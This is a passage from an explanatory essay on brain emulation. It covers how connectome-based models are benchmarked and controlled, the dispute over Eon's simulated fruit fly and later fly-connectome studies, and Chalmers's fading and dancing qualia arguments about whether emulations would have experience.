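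The researchers then repeated the search using data on which connections exist, but not on how strong they are. The best model now worked on the new motion. It also recovered which connections excite and which inhibit, and its error in estimating one cell's influence on another fell more than 30-fold.

When the researchers gave the *true* circuit its past activity but no sensory input, it predicted worse than assuming that every cell stays at its average activity, because the circuit's activity dies away without input. A benchmark that omits sensory input can therefore rank a correct model below a trivial one. Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski recommend giving models the activity of the sensory cells and scoring them mainly on new kinds of stimuli or on perturbations.

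### Perturbing the brain and the model

Suppose neurons A and B always fire together. A may be driving B, or a third neuron may be driving both, and a recording of their undisturbed activity may fit both explanations. An experimenter can test whether A drives B by silencing A and watching B. The usual tool is *optogenetics*, which makes chosen neurons sensitive to light so that a flash can switch them on or off. A judge can then silence A in the model and check whether B changes as it did in the brain.

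Perturbations matter all the more because wiring leaves so much open. Take a single neuron that excites itself:

x(t+1) = g × w × x(t)

The connectome gives the strength of the connection, say w = 1, but not the gain g, which is how strongly the neuron responds to its input. If the activity starts at 1, then after 20 steps it has faded to 0.12 with a gain of 0.9 or grown to 6.7 with a gain of 1.1, even though the wiring diagram is the same. Recording the activity at two successive steps would be enough to find the gain.

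Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied this problem in larger networks. They trained a "student" network to reproduce a "teacher" that had the same connection strengths but different properties in its individual neurons. The shared connectome often did little to constrain the student's activity, but recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons could remove most of the ambiguity. This fits the result from the simulated fish, where the wiring helped so much because the search also had activity to fit. But that search had noiseless activity from every unit. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the best recordings of real animals cover about 80% of the larval zebrafish brain and about half the neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans*.

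The worm is well suited to testing whether wiring predicts activity, since it has only about 300 neurons and biologists have had its wiring diagram since 1986. Randi and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, activated neurons in the worm's head one at a time with light and recorded which others responded. Their atlas covers more than 23,000 pairs of neurons. The responses differed from the predictions of models based on anatomy, partly because neurons also release molecules that reach cells with which they share no synapse, and a connectome doesn't show those routes. Researchers could test a claimed emulation of the worm by activating the same neurons in the model and comparing the responses with the atlas.

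### Behavior in a body, and what to compare it with

A model can also control a simulated body or a robot, and a judge can compare the result with the living animal. Much of the behavior may come from somewhere other than the brain model, even when a video of it is persuasive. The Carboncopies Foundation points out that a body model with built-in programs for balance and gait will turn even badly timed signals into steps. Similarly, if the surroundings leave only one sensible thing to do at each moment, the simulated animal or robot will seem to have chosen it.

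The remedy is to replace the brain model with something that is certainly not an emulation, and run the same test again.

A *random controller* sends meaningless commands to the same body. If the body still walks and grooms convincingly, its built-in programs are producing the movements, not the brain model.

A *hand-written script* might contain a few rules, such as turning toward the stronger smell of food. If the script reaches the food as reliably as the brain model does, the task is too easy to count as evidence that the model works like a brain.

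A *rewired network* is a subtler control. The modeler picks two connections at random, from A to B and from C to D, and swaps their targets, so that A now connects to D and C to B. After many thousands of swaps, each neuron has as many incoming and outgoing connections as before, but the original pattern of connections is gone. If this network performs as well as the original, the success came from the connection counts or some other property that survived the swaps, not from the brain's particular wiring. The result can depend on what the modeler measures. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) attributes a fly larva network's gross response to connection counts and weights, but attributes its routing of inputs to the exact wiring. The control is only fair if the modeler tunes the rewired network as carefully as the original.

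*ApproxBrain* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026) adds a simple control, which keeps only the neurons that receive the stimulus and those that drive the muscles. In one model of a fly's nerve cord, these neurons alone were enough for the task, so success on it would have been no evidence about the thousands of cells in between. In a model of the fly's whole central nervous system, the same control failed every time.

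### How close a match to demand

No model will match a brain moment by moment, however good it is. Synapses release their chemicals partly at random, so even the same brain, returned to the same state, would do something slightly different. If the brain is chaotic, slight differences grow. Suppose they double every 50 milliseconds (an invented rate). An error of one part in a million would be as large as the signal after 20 doublings, which take one second. If the starting state were measured a thousand times more precisely, the error would take only half a second longer to grow that large.

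Sandberg and Bostrom's softer standard avoids this problem by requiring only that the model's error stay below the brain's own noise. To apply it, an experimenter could show an animal the same picture many times. Suppose one neuron fires 10 spikes on average, with a standard deviation of 3. A model neuron that averages 11 spikes would pass, because its error of 1 is smaller than the noise, while one that averages 20 would fail.

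It is tempting to skip the averages and measure how far the model's output lies from a single recording. If the runs are independent, the typical (root-mean-square) distance follows from

distance² = (difference in averages)² + (brain's standard deviation)² + (model's standard deviation)²

| Compared with one run of the brain | Average spikes | Standard deviation | Typical distance |
|---|---|---|---|
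| The same brain again | 10 | 3 | 4.2 |
| Model A | 11 | 3 | 4.4 |
| Model B | 20 | 3 | 10.9 |
| Model C, which always fires exactly 10 | 10 | 0 | 3.0 |

Model C scores better than the brain itself, although it has none of the real neuron's variability. Scores based on average error, including ZAPBench's, tend to favor models that vary too little. Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues acknowledge that their measure captures little of how activity is distributed, and suggest adding others. A judge should at least compare how much the model's activity varies from run to run with how much the brain's does.

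Small errors can also add up across cells. If each of 10,000 neurons fires one spike too many, each error is within that neuron's noise of 3 spikes, but the total is 10,000 spikes too high. If the neurons vary independently, the noise in the total is only 3 × √10,000 = 300 spikes. So the model would have to pass the test on groups of neurons as well as on single ones.

None of this specifies which features of the activity to compare. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Chris Eliasmith* (2019), notes of an interview with the neuroscientist, there is no "magical answer" to how accurate a model of spiking must be. Researchers pick a measure, tune the model to it and then evaluate the model by the same measure, so they remain uncertain about everything it doesn't capture.

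### Internal states or behavior

The Carboncopies Foundation argues that matching a brain's internal states can matter more than performing its tasks. An AI agent succeeds if it finds its way through a maze, whatever goes on inside it, but an emulation should be scored on whether its neurons fire in the same patterns, sequences and rhythms as the living animal's, including when the animal isn't doing anything. The foundation compares a model judged only by its outputs to a digital display that shows the right time because someone feeds it a list of times. People who hope to be uploaded also care about memories and feelings, which may never show in how a body moves.

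Linssen and Koene, who work at the same foundation, nevertheless define fidelity by behavior. They want to test a broad range of a person's skills and measure a model by how closely its results match the original's. One good reason for this is that if the brain has no natural level of description, as they believe, there is no single list of internal states to check. Test results also let people compare models that differ internally and decide whether an expensive improvement changes what the emulated person can do.

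Carboncopies has the better argument about how to decide whether something is an emulation, since the program that counted presses would pass every test of the lamp's behavior. Behavioral tests are more useful afterwards, for choosing among models that already reproduce the brain's dynamics. For example, they can show whether a model with half as many compartments per neuron has lost anything its user would miss.

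Someone judging an emulation of a human brain may have little evidence besides its behavior. Schons estimates that researchers can individually record about 2% of a mouse's neurons and roughly none of a human's, and thinks robust whole-brain recording in mice may not come until late this century, if ever. But researchers can test the method of building emulations in cases where the right answer is known. In its Brain Emulation Challenge, Carboncopies generates artificial brains, shares the data that a scan of them would produce, and checks other teams' reconstructions against the originals. If a method kept passing such tests, and then passed in worms and fish, there would be some reason to trust a human model built with it, even though nobody could check that model cell by cell.

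## The fruit fly as a test case

Brain emulation has come furthest in the fruit fly, *Drosophila melanogaster*. Biologists have mapped its wiring, can switch on chosen neurons in living flies to check a model's predictions, and have built detailed simulations of its body. Eon built its uploaded fly from this kind of work. The central component is a brain model that Philip Shiu built as an academic before he joined the company.

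### The 2024 brain model

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, gave each of 127,400 neurons the same leaky integrate-and-fire equations:

20 ms × dv/dt = (−52 mV − v) + u

5 ms × du/dt = −u

Here v is the neuron's voltage and u is the input it has recently received. Without new input, v settles at −52 millivolts (mV) and u at zero. If v rises above −45 mV, the neuron fires and v returns to −52 mV. Each spike raises u in a receiving neuron by 0.275 mV per synapse if the sender is excitatory, and lowers it by the same amount if the sender is inhibitory. With these values, a single spike can fire the next neuron only through a connection of at least about 160 synapses, so the effects of spikes through weaker connections have to add up.

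The synapse counts come from the connectome, and the signs come from software that predicts each neuron's transmitter. Using the counts as connection strengths is an assumption. Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues (2024) point out in *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* that the wiring shows how neurons can affect one another but not how strongly they do in a living fly.

Shiu and colleagues took every parameter except the 0.275 mV from earlier work. They chose that value so that sugar would trigger MN9, a motor neuron that lifts part of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. MN9's response to sugar is therefore weak evidence for the model by itself, although it depends on the wiring. In response to sugar, MN9 fired in every simulation with the real connection strengths, but in only 1 of 100 with randomly shuffled strengths.

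A better test used 106 cell types from the fly's feeding region. The researchers activated each type in the model, and then in living flies using light. The model predicted that 11 types would make MN9 fire, and 10 of these made real flies extend the proboscis. Of the 95 types for which it predicted no response, 4 also made flies extend the proboscis. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. Because most cell types don't move the proboscis, always predicting "no response" would have been right for 87% of them, so getting 10 out of 11 positive predictions right is more impressive than the overall score.

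The model's failures also suggest what it is missing. A cell type called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis but does nothing in the model. Shiu and colleagues suspect that Phantom inhibits a neuron that normally holds feeding back. Every neuron in the model is silent until stimulated, so Phantom has nothing to inhibit. Another type, Usnea, seems to depend on neuropeptides, a class of neuromodulator that the model leaves out.

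The model falls short of a minimal brain emulation, which requires diverse cell types, because all its neurons have the same properties. Even so, it made correct predictions about the fly brain, which its makers then checked in real flies. This is stronger evidence than anything in Eon's later demonstration.

### How Eon's fly works

In Eon's video, a simulated fly walks toward slices of banana, stops to clean its antennae, and then eats. Two days after the announcement, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) set out the method, a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds:

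1. Something happens in the virtual world, and software activates matching sensory neurons. Sugar activates taste neurons, and "virtual dust" activates touch neurons in the antennae.
2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds.
3. Software reads the activity of a few output neurons that the team picked by hand. Most are *descending neurons*, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Two of them, DNa01 and DNa02, control steering, another controls forward speed, and others trigger grooming. MN9 triggers feeding.
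4. Body controllers turn these signals into movement, which changes what the fly senses next.

The walking comes from step 4. Eon used slightly modified controllers from NeuroMechFly, a published simulation of the fly's body, that had already been trained to imitate walking flies. In a real fly, roughly 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord control the legs, and Eon's model contains none of them. The company compares its method to predicting a car's course from the steering wheel, accelerator and brake without simulating the engine. The comparison is fair, but it means the video isn't evidence that the brain model can coordinate six legs. A real fly also has over 1,000 descending neurons, many of which act in groups.

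Vision contributes even less. A separate model of the fly's visual system feeds activity into the brain model, but Eon Systems calls this activity somewhat "decorative" because it hardly affects behavior. According to the Carboncopies Foundation, the flashing neurons beside the fly in the video come from this visual model. A viewer would naturally assume those neurons were steering the fly.

### The announcement and the dispute

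Andregg announced that the fly had "91% behavior accuracy" using only the connections, their synapse counts and signs, and the simple neuron model. Neither he nor the technical post explains what the 91% measures. The nearest published figure is the accuracy of over 90% in Shiu's screen of cell types. If that is the source, the 91% refers to the response of one motor neuron in a model without a body.

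Andregg did mention that the team couldn't trace the motor neurons, because the scan didn't include the body, and that the model can't form long-term memories. Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross went further, calling the fly "a copy of a biological brain" in a remark quoted by Gizmodo. The company is much more cautious in its technical post. It describes the work as an integration of existing models, with links between brain and body that the team set somewhat arbitrarily by hand. Hunger, hormones and learning are largely missing. The company also warns against taking the result as proof that wiring alone can reproduce everything a fly does.

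The essay *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* argues that a short script could replace the brain model and the video would look much the same, though it does not dispute the engineering. The script would make the fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus told The Transmitter that a random network might also produce a walking fly in this setup, and that Eon had not published enough for anyone to tell whether its model was better.

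In an interview with The Verge, quoted in the essay, Andregg replied that he doesn't think of uploading as "a binary concept" and that it has different levels. The essay answers that Shiu's model would then already have been a partial upload in 2024, as would any model built on anatomical wiring. Andregg has a point, since the roadmap's success criteria also form a scale. But a claim of partial success has to specify which part succeeded, and "We've uploaded a fruit fly" doesn't. In March the company said it was drafting a framework for specifying the fidelity of emulations and uploads. It does not appear to have published one by early December 2026.

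### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

Later that March, Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington responded with a deliberately absurd model. *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026) used artificial neural networks to connect a network based on the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* to a simulated fly body. The team kept the worm network fixed and trained the connecting networks by *deep reinforcement learning*, which adjusts a network by trial and error to earn a reward. They rewarded movement like a real fly's, and the simulated fly walked.

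If a trained network connects a brain model to a body, the body's walking is therefore no evidence for the brain model, because the network may have learned to produce the walking. But the experiment doesn't reproduce Eon's method exactly, since Eon trained its controllers to walk and then chose by hand which neurons would steer them. The experiment also doesn't undermine Shiu's predictions about feeding, which involved no trained network.

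Brunton and colleagues suggest that a randomly connected network would have worked as well as the worm's. Reviewers for the journal eLife pointed out that the team hadn't tried one. Worms crawl by bending rhythmically, so the worm network might have supplied a useful rhythm for the legs, and a behavior such as visual navigation might be harder to produce with it.

Real wiring can help even when much of a controller's performance comes from training. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a controller with the same connections as the fly's brain. On the sharpest turns, its average angle error was 8.3 degrees, compared with 13.6 for a rewired version and 13.9 for a conventional neural network. But the model treats the transmitter glutamate as excitatory, whereas experiments on the fly's sense of smell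 found it to be inhibitory. Training apparently made up for any errors this caused, so good performance doesn't show that the model's biology is accurate.

### Models with a nerve cord

Two new connectomes removed one of the demonstration's main limitations by letting modelers follow a path from a sensory neuron to a motor neuron within one animal. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates, Phelps and colleagues, 2026) maps the brain and nerve cord of a female fly together. On September 3, 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a map of a male fly's whole central nervous system, made with the Janelia Research Campus and others.

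Within days, people were posting videos of the male connectome playing the video games Doom and Beat Saber. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the demonstrations whose source he could find. Most lacked a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber model had learned one track, made little use of its visual input and couldn't play other tracks. Other projects trained a flexible network on top of the connectome or adjusted the connectome's own weights, so the original wiring hardly mattered.

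Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, avoided training altogether. They turned the female connectome into a network of 172,433 units with 35.7 million synapses, and kept all of Shiu's parameters. (About 6,400 of the units carry non-neuronal labels, mostly as glia, but they almost never fire.)

Before giving the network a body, the team tested 15 pathways whose function biologists already knew. They wrote down the criteria in advance and compared each result with that of a rewired network. Seven passed outright, four passed with an added condition or reservation, and four failed. A pathway generally worked if it supplied at least about 2% of its target's input.

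One of the conditional cases involves gap junctions, which the connectome doesn't record. A spike in the *giant fiber* triggers the fly's emergency take-off partly through these junctions, and the chemical synapses alone were too weak to fire the jump muscle's motor neuron. When the researchers manually added a connection equivalent to 208 synapses on each side, the motor neuron fired once for every spike in the giant fiber.

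Two of the pathways that passed would turn the simulated fly the wrong way. In a living fly, activating DNa02 on one side shortens the steps on that side, so the fly turns toward it. In the silent network, activating DNa02 instead increased the signal to the legs on that side, which would turn the fly away. As in Phantom's case, this happened because nothing can reduce the firing of neurons that are already silent. DNa02 still passed because the criterion required a stronger signal on the activated side. PFL3, another steering pathway, passed for the same reason. If a pass had required turning the right way, five pathways would have passed outright instead of seven. With light background activity, DNa02 correctly reduced the signal on its own side, but the effect narrowly missed the team's threshold.

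The network's response to odors was also wrong. In a real fly, an odor activates 5 to 10% of the *Kenyon cells*, neurons that help the fly learn about smells. In the model, any odor activated about 68%, and the activity continued after the input stopped. Minnick and colleagues traced the problem to a feedback loop involving 105 neurons in the first relay for smell. Real neurons of this class excite their partners largely through gap junctions, but the model treats all their chemical synapses as full-strength excitation. Scaling these neurons' output to 0.15 of its original value lowered the median share of Kenyon cells activated, across eight odors, to 6.8%. The team chose 0.15 by a rule fixed in advance, but they were still adjusting the model to fit the animal.

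### Where the navigation came from

Minnick and colleagues then put the original, unscaled network into the NeuroMechFly body. Twenty simulated flies each explored nine arenas that together held 32 odor sources. On average, the intact network reached 95% of them, while a rewired network reached 18%. The team also recorded the intact fly's leg commands and replayed them, without input from the network, from a start rotated by 30 degrees. The replays reached 2% of the sources, compared with 94% when the network received feedback from the same start.

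These numbers seem to show that the connectome can navigate. But the network doesn't calculate which way to turn. A hand-written rule compares the odor on the two sides of the head and shortens the fly's steps on the side where it is stronger, multiplying them by

1 − 0.8 × |e| × v

The rule calculates e, the left–right difference, on a scale from −1 to 1. A difference of only 1% makes e almost exactly 1 or −1. The network supplies v, the *valence*, which is the firing of neurons that promote approach minus the firing of neurons that promote avoidance, after scaling.

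The intact network's average valence was 1.41. With |e| = 1, the formula gives −0.13, which the software raises to its minimum of 0.3, so the fly turns sharply toward the odor. The rewired network's valence was 0.11, for which the formula gives 0.91, so the fly hardly turns.

The valence comes from neurons in the *mushroom body*, the fly's center for learning about smells. When the team removed the mushroom body and held the valence at 1.44, the fly again reached all three sources in a smaller arena. Minnick and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show that the connectome computes the turn.

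Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, rebuilt the experiment to find out how much the network contributed. The rebuilt fly reached fewer sources than the original, but intact and rewired networks still differed in the same way. He then fixed the valence at 1 for all the networks.

| Average sources reached, out of 32 | Minnick and colleagues | Muñoz Arias's rebuild | Rebuild with valence fixed at 1 |
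|---|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 30.25 | 22.8 | 23.5 |
| Rewired network | 5.80 | 6.2 | 22.9 |
| Mushroom body removed | 3.45 | 2.7 | 24.8 |
| Random walk | 2.20 | 1.9 | |

A rewired network navigated as well as the real one when the valence was fixed, and the intact fly did no better than a random walk when the odor rule was switched off. The difference between 95% and 18% therefore shows that the real wiring produces a strong approach signal and the rewired version doesn't, but not that the wiring contains a working navigation system. A rewired control can only test what the network passes to the body, which for finding odors was mostly one number. Anyone judging such a demonstration should also ask what happens when a constant replaces the network's output.

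The learned avoidance also comes from a change in this number. Minnick and colleagues added a rule that weakens certain synapses from the Kenyon cells when a punishment signal is on, and they supplied that signal themselves. Training lowered the valence from 1.41 to −0.33, a value at which the hand-written rule turns the fly away from the odor. Every fly reached the source before training, and none of the 20 did afterwards.

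But in the original network, punishment without the odor had almost the same effect, because most Kenyon cells were firing anyway, so the flies hadn't learned to associate the odor with punishment. In the network scaled to 0.15, they had. None of the 20 flies punished with the odor present reached its source afterwards, while all 20 punished without it did. This is a better result than the navigation score, because the same rule weakened the synapses in both groups, which differed only in whether the odor was present during training.

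### What the wiring did without a hand-written rule

In his own experiments, Muñoz Arias ran both the female and the male connectome and labeled every engineered part he added. Several reflexes came from the wiring. Sugar on the mouthparts extended the proboscis in all ten runs, five with each connectome. When he pushed a leg joint, the network activated muscles that resisted the push. In the male model, an approaching dark disc also triggered the signal for take-off.

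Neither network produced coordinated movement. The fly tipped over with six legs on the ground, and in free flight it tilted past 45 degrees within 28 to 245 milliseconds. Sugar under the feet never triggered feeding, although it does in real flies. The two connectomes also produced different behavior. For example, a touch on one antenna made the male model back away, but not the female one.

Muñoz Arias cites two other studies from 2026 that ran whole nervous systems in simulated bodies. Amandeep tested both connectomes against a graded series of shuffled networks. Aldunate Rodríguez cataloged which behaviors emerge from the male connectome and which do not.

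### Which success criterion these models approach

On the roadmap's list of criteria, the new connectomes come close to a complete scan (1b), at least for chemical synapses. With transmitter predictions and cell-type labels, they are also partway to a brain database (2). A functional brain emulation (3) has to show a substantial range of the species' basic brain activity, such as sleep or waking. The models approach this criterion by reproducing some pathways from sensation to movement, but they don't meet it, because a network that stays silent until someone stimulates it has neither waking nor sleeping activity. Minnick and colleagues leave it to future work to match the background activity to recordings from walking flies. A species-generic emulation (4) is much further off, since it needs the full range of fly behavior, and these models can't yet produce walking without engineered help.

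None of this is evidence of a mind emulation, which must first be a sufficiently accurate brain emulation. The successes also don't help settle whether a virtual fly feels anything, because a sugar reflex could work the same way with or without experience.

The evidence that a model has captured an individual fly is no better, even though each connectome comes from one particular fly. Muñoz Arias shuffled connections among neurons of the same type, and the male model's MN9 still fired at 51 to 54 spikes per second in response to sugar, compared with 51 before. A model can therefore pass the feeding test with wiring that no actual fly has. The leg reflex did depend on finer details of the wiring in most of his tests, so some of what might distinguish one fly from another does affect behavior. But to show that a model had captured a particular fly, researchers would have to measure that fly's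 habits before scanning it, then find that the model matched them better than it matched those of other flies.

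## Whether copying the brain's organization copies experience

Suppose an emulation of a human brain passes every test of activity, perturbation and behavior. It is then a very good brain emulation, but calling it a mind emulation requires a further premise, that a system with the brain's organization also has the brain's experience. Recordings cannot establish this premise, because they would look the same whether or not the emulation felt anything. Philosophers have tried to establish it by argument.

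### Functionalism and multiple realizability

Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by what causes it and what it causes. On this view, pain is the state that injury typically causes and that leads to wincing, worry and a wish for it to stop.

Functionalists disagree about how much of the brain's internal processing is part of the functional role. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, distinguishes two versions. According to *input–output functionalism*, systems whose outputs depend on their inputs in the same way have the same mental properties, whatever happens in between. *Mainstream functionalism* also requires the same internal processing, neuron by neuron, so a system that matches the brain's inputs and outputs but is wired differently might have no mind. If the lamp with the three-position dial had a mind, the program that counted presses would have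 the same mind according to the first version but not the second.

Most functionalists also accept *multiple realizability*, the thesis that many distinct physical kinds might realize the same mental state. The usual example, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, is pain. Criterion 6b (mind emulation) is the first to assume this thesis. Functionalism doesn't imply it, because a causal role might define pain even if only one material in the universe could fill that role.

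Sandberg and Bostrom add that enough apparent success with emulation would be persuasive evidence for multiple realizability. This is doubtful in the case of experience, because an emulation that filled a social role would look just as successful if it felt nothing. Sandberg and Bostrom don't strictly need to assume physicalism, since an emulation would also have a mind under some non-physicalist theories.

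Multiple realizability is also too weak to show that a brain emulation has experiences. If humans and octopuses both feel pain, then pain is multiply realizable, even if no computer ever feels it. The argument for emulation needs a principle that covers the particular system built.

### The principle of organizational invariance

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, proposes one. A *functional organization* specifies a set of components, the states each can be in, and how each component's next state and the system's outputs depend on earlier states and inputs. In the earlier notation, it is the update rule f and the output rule g, with the state x divided into parts. It does not specify what the parts are made of.

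Two systems with the same organization, in corresponding states, are *functional isomorphs*. (The states have to correspond because a sleeping twin could share someone's organization without sharing her experiences.) The *principle of organizational invariance* holds that any functional isomorph of a conscious system has exactly the same kind of experience, as long as the two share their organization at a grain fine enough to determine how the system is disposed to behave. Chalmers thinks that the level of neurons is probably fine enough in the brain, and that a coarser level might be.

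He proposes this as a law of nature, not a truth of logic. He grants that one can coherently imagine an isomorph with no experience (*absent qualia*), or one that has a blue experience where the original has a red one (*inverted qualia*). But he claims that neither can occur in the actual world, and he offers a thought experiment against each.

### Fading qualia

Chalmers imagines himself at a basketball game, with a throbbing headache and bright red and yellow uniforms in front of him. Robot has the same functional organization as Chalmers, but with silicon chips instead of neurons. Chalmers argues that supposing Robot experiences nothing leads to an incredible conclusion. Each premise of his argument also depends on an assumption about the parts that replace the neurons.

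| Premise | What it assumes about the parts |
|---|---|
| 1. A series of systems connects Chalmers to Robot. Each has one more chip in place of a neuron, and all are functional isomorphs. | A chip can do everything the neuron does that matters to the rest of the system. If glia matter, they get replacements too. |
| 2. If Robot has no experience, then somewhere along the series experience either vanishes suddenly or fades. | Nothing about their size. |
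| 3. It doesn't vanish suddenly, because no known fundamental law contains such a jump. | The steps can be smaller than a neuron, down to a few molecules. |
| 4. If it fades, some system in the middle, "Joe", sees tepid pink but believes he sees bright red. | The chips preserve whatever fixes Joe's beliefs. |
| 5. A rational conscious being with nothing wrong with him can't be so mistaken about his own experience. | "Nothing wrong" means that the organization which the chips preserve is intact. |

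So experience neither vanishes nor fades, and Robot has it too.

One objection is that the argument resembles the puzzle in which removing one grain never turns a heap of sand into a non-heap, so a single grain must be a heap. Chalmers replies that he never assumes one chip can't make a difference. He allows that experience might come in degrees, and objects to the middle of the series only because Joe would be wrong about his own experience. Another objection cites patients blinded by brain damage who insist that they can see. Chalmers answers that their capacity to form beliefs is damaged, whereas Joe reasons as well as anyone.

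The philosopher John Searle imagined the series from the patient's point of view. As the chips go in, the patient finds that he is going blind. He wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly report a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in Joe's brain corresponds to the new thought "I can't see", because his remaining neurons are doing just what they would have done without the chips. This reply works against anyone who thinks a change of belief requires a change in the brain's processing, but it leaves open the possibility that Joe's experience fades without his having any thought about it.

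### Dancing qualia

The second argument is meant to show that isomorphs have the same kind of experience as the original. Suppose that Chalmers sees red where his silicon isomorph sees blue, and that ten steps lead from one to the other, each replacing a tenth of the brain. Ten unnoticeable changes can't lead from red to blue, so at least two neighbors in the series must have noticeably different experiences. For simplicity, suppose these two are Chalmers and "Bill", who has a silicon circuit in one small region and sees blue.

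Chalmers then imagines having a copy of Bill's circuit in his own head as a backup, with a switch that transfers control between it and the natural circuit. Flipping the switch would make him in effect the same system as Bill, so his experience would change from red to blue. Flipping it repeatedly would make the colors alternate. Yet his organization would stay the same throughout, so he would show no surprise and never form the belief that something odd had happened. Chalmers finds it incredible that anyone could miss such a large change while paying full attention, and concludes that the isomorphs' experiences never differed. The same argument counts against absent qualia, with the switch changing experience from vivid to faint and back.

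The replaced region can't be too large. If it were half the brain, flipping the switch might create a new person, who would have no earlier experience to compare with the present one. The argument also can't rule out tiny inversions, such as between two neighboring shades of dark red.

Chalmers adds that if material details affected experience, the colors we see might be changing now, since the molecules in our neurons change constantly while their functions stay the same. He sees no principled basis other than function for deciding which physical changes affect experience. But someone who thinks living tissue matters can use that as the basis, because a neuron with new molecules is still a living neuron.

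Chalmers originally thought the dancing qualia argument was stronger, but he now prefers the fading qualia argument, according to Mogensen's *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (2025).

### Whether experience could change unnoticed

Both arguments depend on trusting the judgments of partly replaced people, and Schwitzgebel thinks the arguments' intended audience has no reason to trust them. In *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* (2024), he considers someone who is neutral about whether Robot is conscious. If she could take Robot's word for it, she wouldn't need the argument. She shouldn't take the word of the system one neuron short of Robot either, because it is almost the same machine and makes the same reports. She could start by trusting Chalmers and extend that trust along the series, or start by distrusting Robot and work back, and the set-up doesn't favor either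 starting point.

Schwitzgebel also explains why Joe's error would be unsurprising. Suppose, as a simplification, that one part of the brain introspects by reading signals from the others. If a silicon visual area sends the same signal that a natural one would, introspection will yield "red" whether or not there is any red experience. Switching between two visual areas would fool introspection just as a device that turns a red tree's light green would lead a person with perfect eyesight to call the tree green.

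Mogensen reports a related objection from the philosopher Ned Block, which is that Joe's introspection is badly inaccurate, and that this counts as something wrong with him in the ordinary sense. Chalmers denies that anything is wrong with Joe because his organization is intact, but whether an intact organization is enough for accurate introspection is the question in dispute.

The critics are right that Premise 5 looks obvious only to someone who already expects experience to follow function. The arguments still show that anyone who thinks material matters has to accept that conscious, clear-headed people could have beliefs about their experience that no longer match it. Chalmers presents this as a case for the principle's plausibility and says that conclusive proof isn't available. Schwitzgebel grants that treating the whole series alike would be more elegant. He also accepts Chalmers's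 conclusion, but his reason is that it would be odd luck if humans, among all the intelligent species that probably exist in the universe, were among the few made of the right material.

Chalmers suggests someone could in principle install the switch and try it. He expects to report a constant red, and thinks the evidence would be hard to dispute. But the circuit's design guarantees that report whether or not the experience changes, so the experiment couldn't show whether it does.

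Mogensen tries to avoid Joe's error. Suppose a pattern must be a pattern of *brain* activity to count as consciousness, just as a liquid must be made of H₂O to count as water. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that the thing carrying it is a brain. Mogensen compares this to gradually replacing the bronze in a statue of Aristotle with gold. At some point it is indeterminate whether the statue is still a bronze of Aristotle, but it never becomes a bronze of someone else. Similarly, it becomes indeterminate whether Joe has his vivid experience of the game, but he never has a faint one instead. So he is never definitely conscious while holding false beliefs about what he feels.

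This reply needs a second assumption. If surgeons replaced only the neurons for vision, one might expect Joe to keep his hearing and lose his sight without noticing, and the original argument would apply again. Mogensen therefore assumes *holism*, the view that each part of an experience is conscious only as part of the whole. Joe's hearing then can't remain definitely conscious while his sight disappears. Chalmers accepts a form of holism, which makes the reply awkward for him. Some philosophers reject holism because they think a small visual area can produce experience by itself. But such an area might produce experience that its owner can't report, which is also a reason to doubt premise 5.

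Mogensen acknowledges that his assumptions are controversial, and many philosophers cannot conceive of a state that is neither conscious nor unconscious. But his reply shows that someone who thinks consciousness is biological can reject the argument without supposing people are wildly wrong about themselves.

### From replaced neurons to a scanned brain

In *Mind Uploading* (2014), excerpted from a 2010 paper, Chalmers applies this reasoning to emulation. He assumes a perfect upload, in which computational elements duplicate the input and output of every neuron and any smaller part that matters. He then imagines tiny machines that learn each neuron's behavior, take its place, and move the processing to a computer by radio. If consciousness neither vanishes nor fades during this process, the completed upload is conscious.

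This also answers the common objection that a simulated rainstorm isn't wet. Chalmers points out that a simulated computer *is* a computer. Being a computer depends only on organization, which a simulation can preserve, while being wet depends on more than that. The comparison can't show whether consciousness is more like being a computer or being wet, so the replacement arguments are still needed to settle that.

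Most proposals for emulation start from a scan rather than replacing the brain part by part. If experience depends only on how a system is organized now, this makes no difference, because a perfect scan and a perfect gradual replacement produce systems with the same organization. In *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* (2015), Wiley and Koene imagine replacing the neurons faster and faster, until all of them are replaced at once, and ask how the rate could matter when the physical product is identical. They discuss whether the person survives, but the point is easier to accept for experience, since a copy can be conscious without being the same person.

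If experience depends on a system's history, copying the brain's organization would not be enough to copy experience. Chalmers concedes that his dancing qualia argument can't rule this out, because its switch can't vary someone's past. He finds the view unattractive, since a distant past would have to affect present experience without leaving any trace in the brain. The argument has a similar gap for speed. A circuit as slow as the Fudan model can't take over from a natural one, so the test would have to use a sped-up version.

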